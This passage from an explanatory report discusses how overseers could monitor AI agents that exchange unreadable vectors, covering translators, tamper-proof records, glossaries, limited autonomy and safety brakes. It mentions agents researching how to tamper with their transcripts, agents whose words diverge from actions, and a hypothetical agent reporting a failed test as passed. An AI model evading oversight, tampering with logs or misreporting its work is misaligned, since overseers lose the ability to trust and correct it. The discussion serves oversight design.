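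The cost also affects competition, because a company that keeps its agents' messages readable pays for extra tokens, while its rivals may not. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says that companies and countries are in a race "without rules", and calls for legislation and international cooperation on AI safety. A national law would hold all companies in that country to the same rule, but it would be difficult to enforce because nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the models inside it exchange text or vectors. Inspectors would need access to the systems themselves.

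Critics can also argue that readable text creates false confidence, and Google's result supports them. A company might satisfy a rule by keeping millions of English messages that nobody reads, or that leave out what matters. This is a good reason not to treat readability as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to permit unreadable codes, because overseers who can be misled by text would usually have even less information without it.

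### What could replace reading?

Developers could let agents use other codes if they provided a translator that had passed the kinds of tests researchers use to check a decoded message. For oversight, the translator would have to work on the few messages that matter most. Suppose a company's agents send a million messages a day, ten of which reveal a danger. A translator that missed all ten could still be right about 99.999% of the messages. Another translator that made 1% of the harmless messages sound alarming would give staff about 10,000 false alarms to check every day.

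A company should therefore test its translator with dangerous messages whose meaning it already knows, and report those results separately. It would have to repeat the tests as the agents' code changed. Translation also uses some of the computing time the code was meant to save. Waiting for the translation before acting would slow the agents down too, but if they don't wait, the warning may arrive too late.

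Independent records show what agents do without anyone having to translate their messages. Baronchelli reports that Microsoft wants such evidence because models don't always do what they say. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents researched how to tamper with their transcripts. The records therefore have to come from systems that the agents can't change, such as the electricity meters in the town or the bank that handles an agent's payments. Microsoft also proposes that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions it needs. Without separate identities, a meter might show that an agent switched off the chargers but not which agent did it.

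Keeping the messages as well can take a lot of storage when they are vectors. A million caches of a thousand tokens each would fill 147 terabytes, at the 147 megabytes each calculated earlier, while a million texts of the same length would fill about 4 gigabytes. It would take less storage to save the agents' inputs, the exact versions of the models and any random choices they made, so that investigators could recalculate the messages later.

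If people could not read the messages, investigators would need to run the models themselves. They could replace one message with another and see whether the agents still caused the blackout. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR already wants researchers to be able to run the models in thorough investigations, so that they can reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also asks for complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data for similar incidents.

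Records of actions are much less useful as an early warning. If the battery agent plans to report a failed test as passed, the meters will show nothing until it does. Scribner quotes the writer Linch's warning that without English, people "can only observe whether a model is safe through behavior". An agent might behave well for months because it hasn't yet faced a situation in which it would do harm.

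Where agents still use words, overseers can keep a glossary of the terms they coin. Baronchelli argues that people have to read agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean. Software could flag new terms as they spread, and a person could define each one and attach examples of what agents did after using it. This should take fairly little work, because most of the names that Baronchelli and colleagues tracked stayed local. But a few do become important. In the simulated towns, agents built 50 tools that others could use by name, and 29 of these were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

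A term that names a tool is relatively easy to define, because people can inspect what the tool does. A warning such as "The ledger remembers" is harder to define. SmarterArticles reports that agents used it more than 5,000 times, and its meaning could have shifted without any agent saying so. A glossary would therefore need regular checks against the agents' recent behaviour. It would be almost useless for vectors, which may never repeat exactly.

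Overseers could also give agents less autonomy when their messages are hard to understand. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft thinks developers should let advanced agents do research more independently only if people can monitor them. The company also wants governments to set graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research, with stronger safeguards as the systems become more capable and independent. On the town's grid, agents that write English might be free to move power within safe limits, while agents that exchange vectors might only be allowed to recommend changes for a person to approve.

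Approval takes a lot of time if agents make many decisions. If they propose 2,000 changes a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 67 hours, or more than eight eight-hour shifts. People under that pressure might approve most proposals without properly checking them.

It would take less work to let the agents act alone as long as each action is small. But Darius and colleagues point out that good behaviour by each part of a system doesn't guarantee a good result overall, and one scenario they study is emergent communication in a smart grid. Suppose 10,000 chargers may each draw up to 7 kilowatts without approval. If the agents developed a signal that made all the chargers start at once, demand would rise by 70 megawatts within seconds, although no agent had exceeded its limit. The town would also need a limit on total demand.

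For the most serious cases, Microsoft proposes an external safety brake that can pause, isolate or shut down agents. A brake works even if nobody can read the agents' messages, but a town whose electricity supply they manage still needs power after they stop. Darius and colleagues say that autonomous agents need to recognise when to hand control to people. The person who takes over then has to know what the agents were doing and what commitments they had made to each other.

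Agents that normally use another code could keep a short report in plain English for this purpose, listing their current tasks, commitments and known faults. The report might be wrong or out of date. To find out before an emergency, the town could hold regular drills in which it disconnects one agent and has a person do its job using only the report and the meters.
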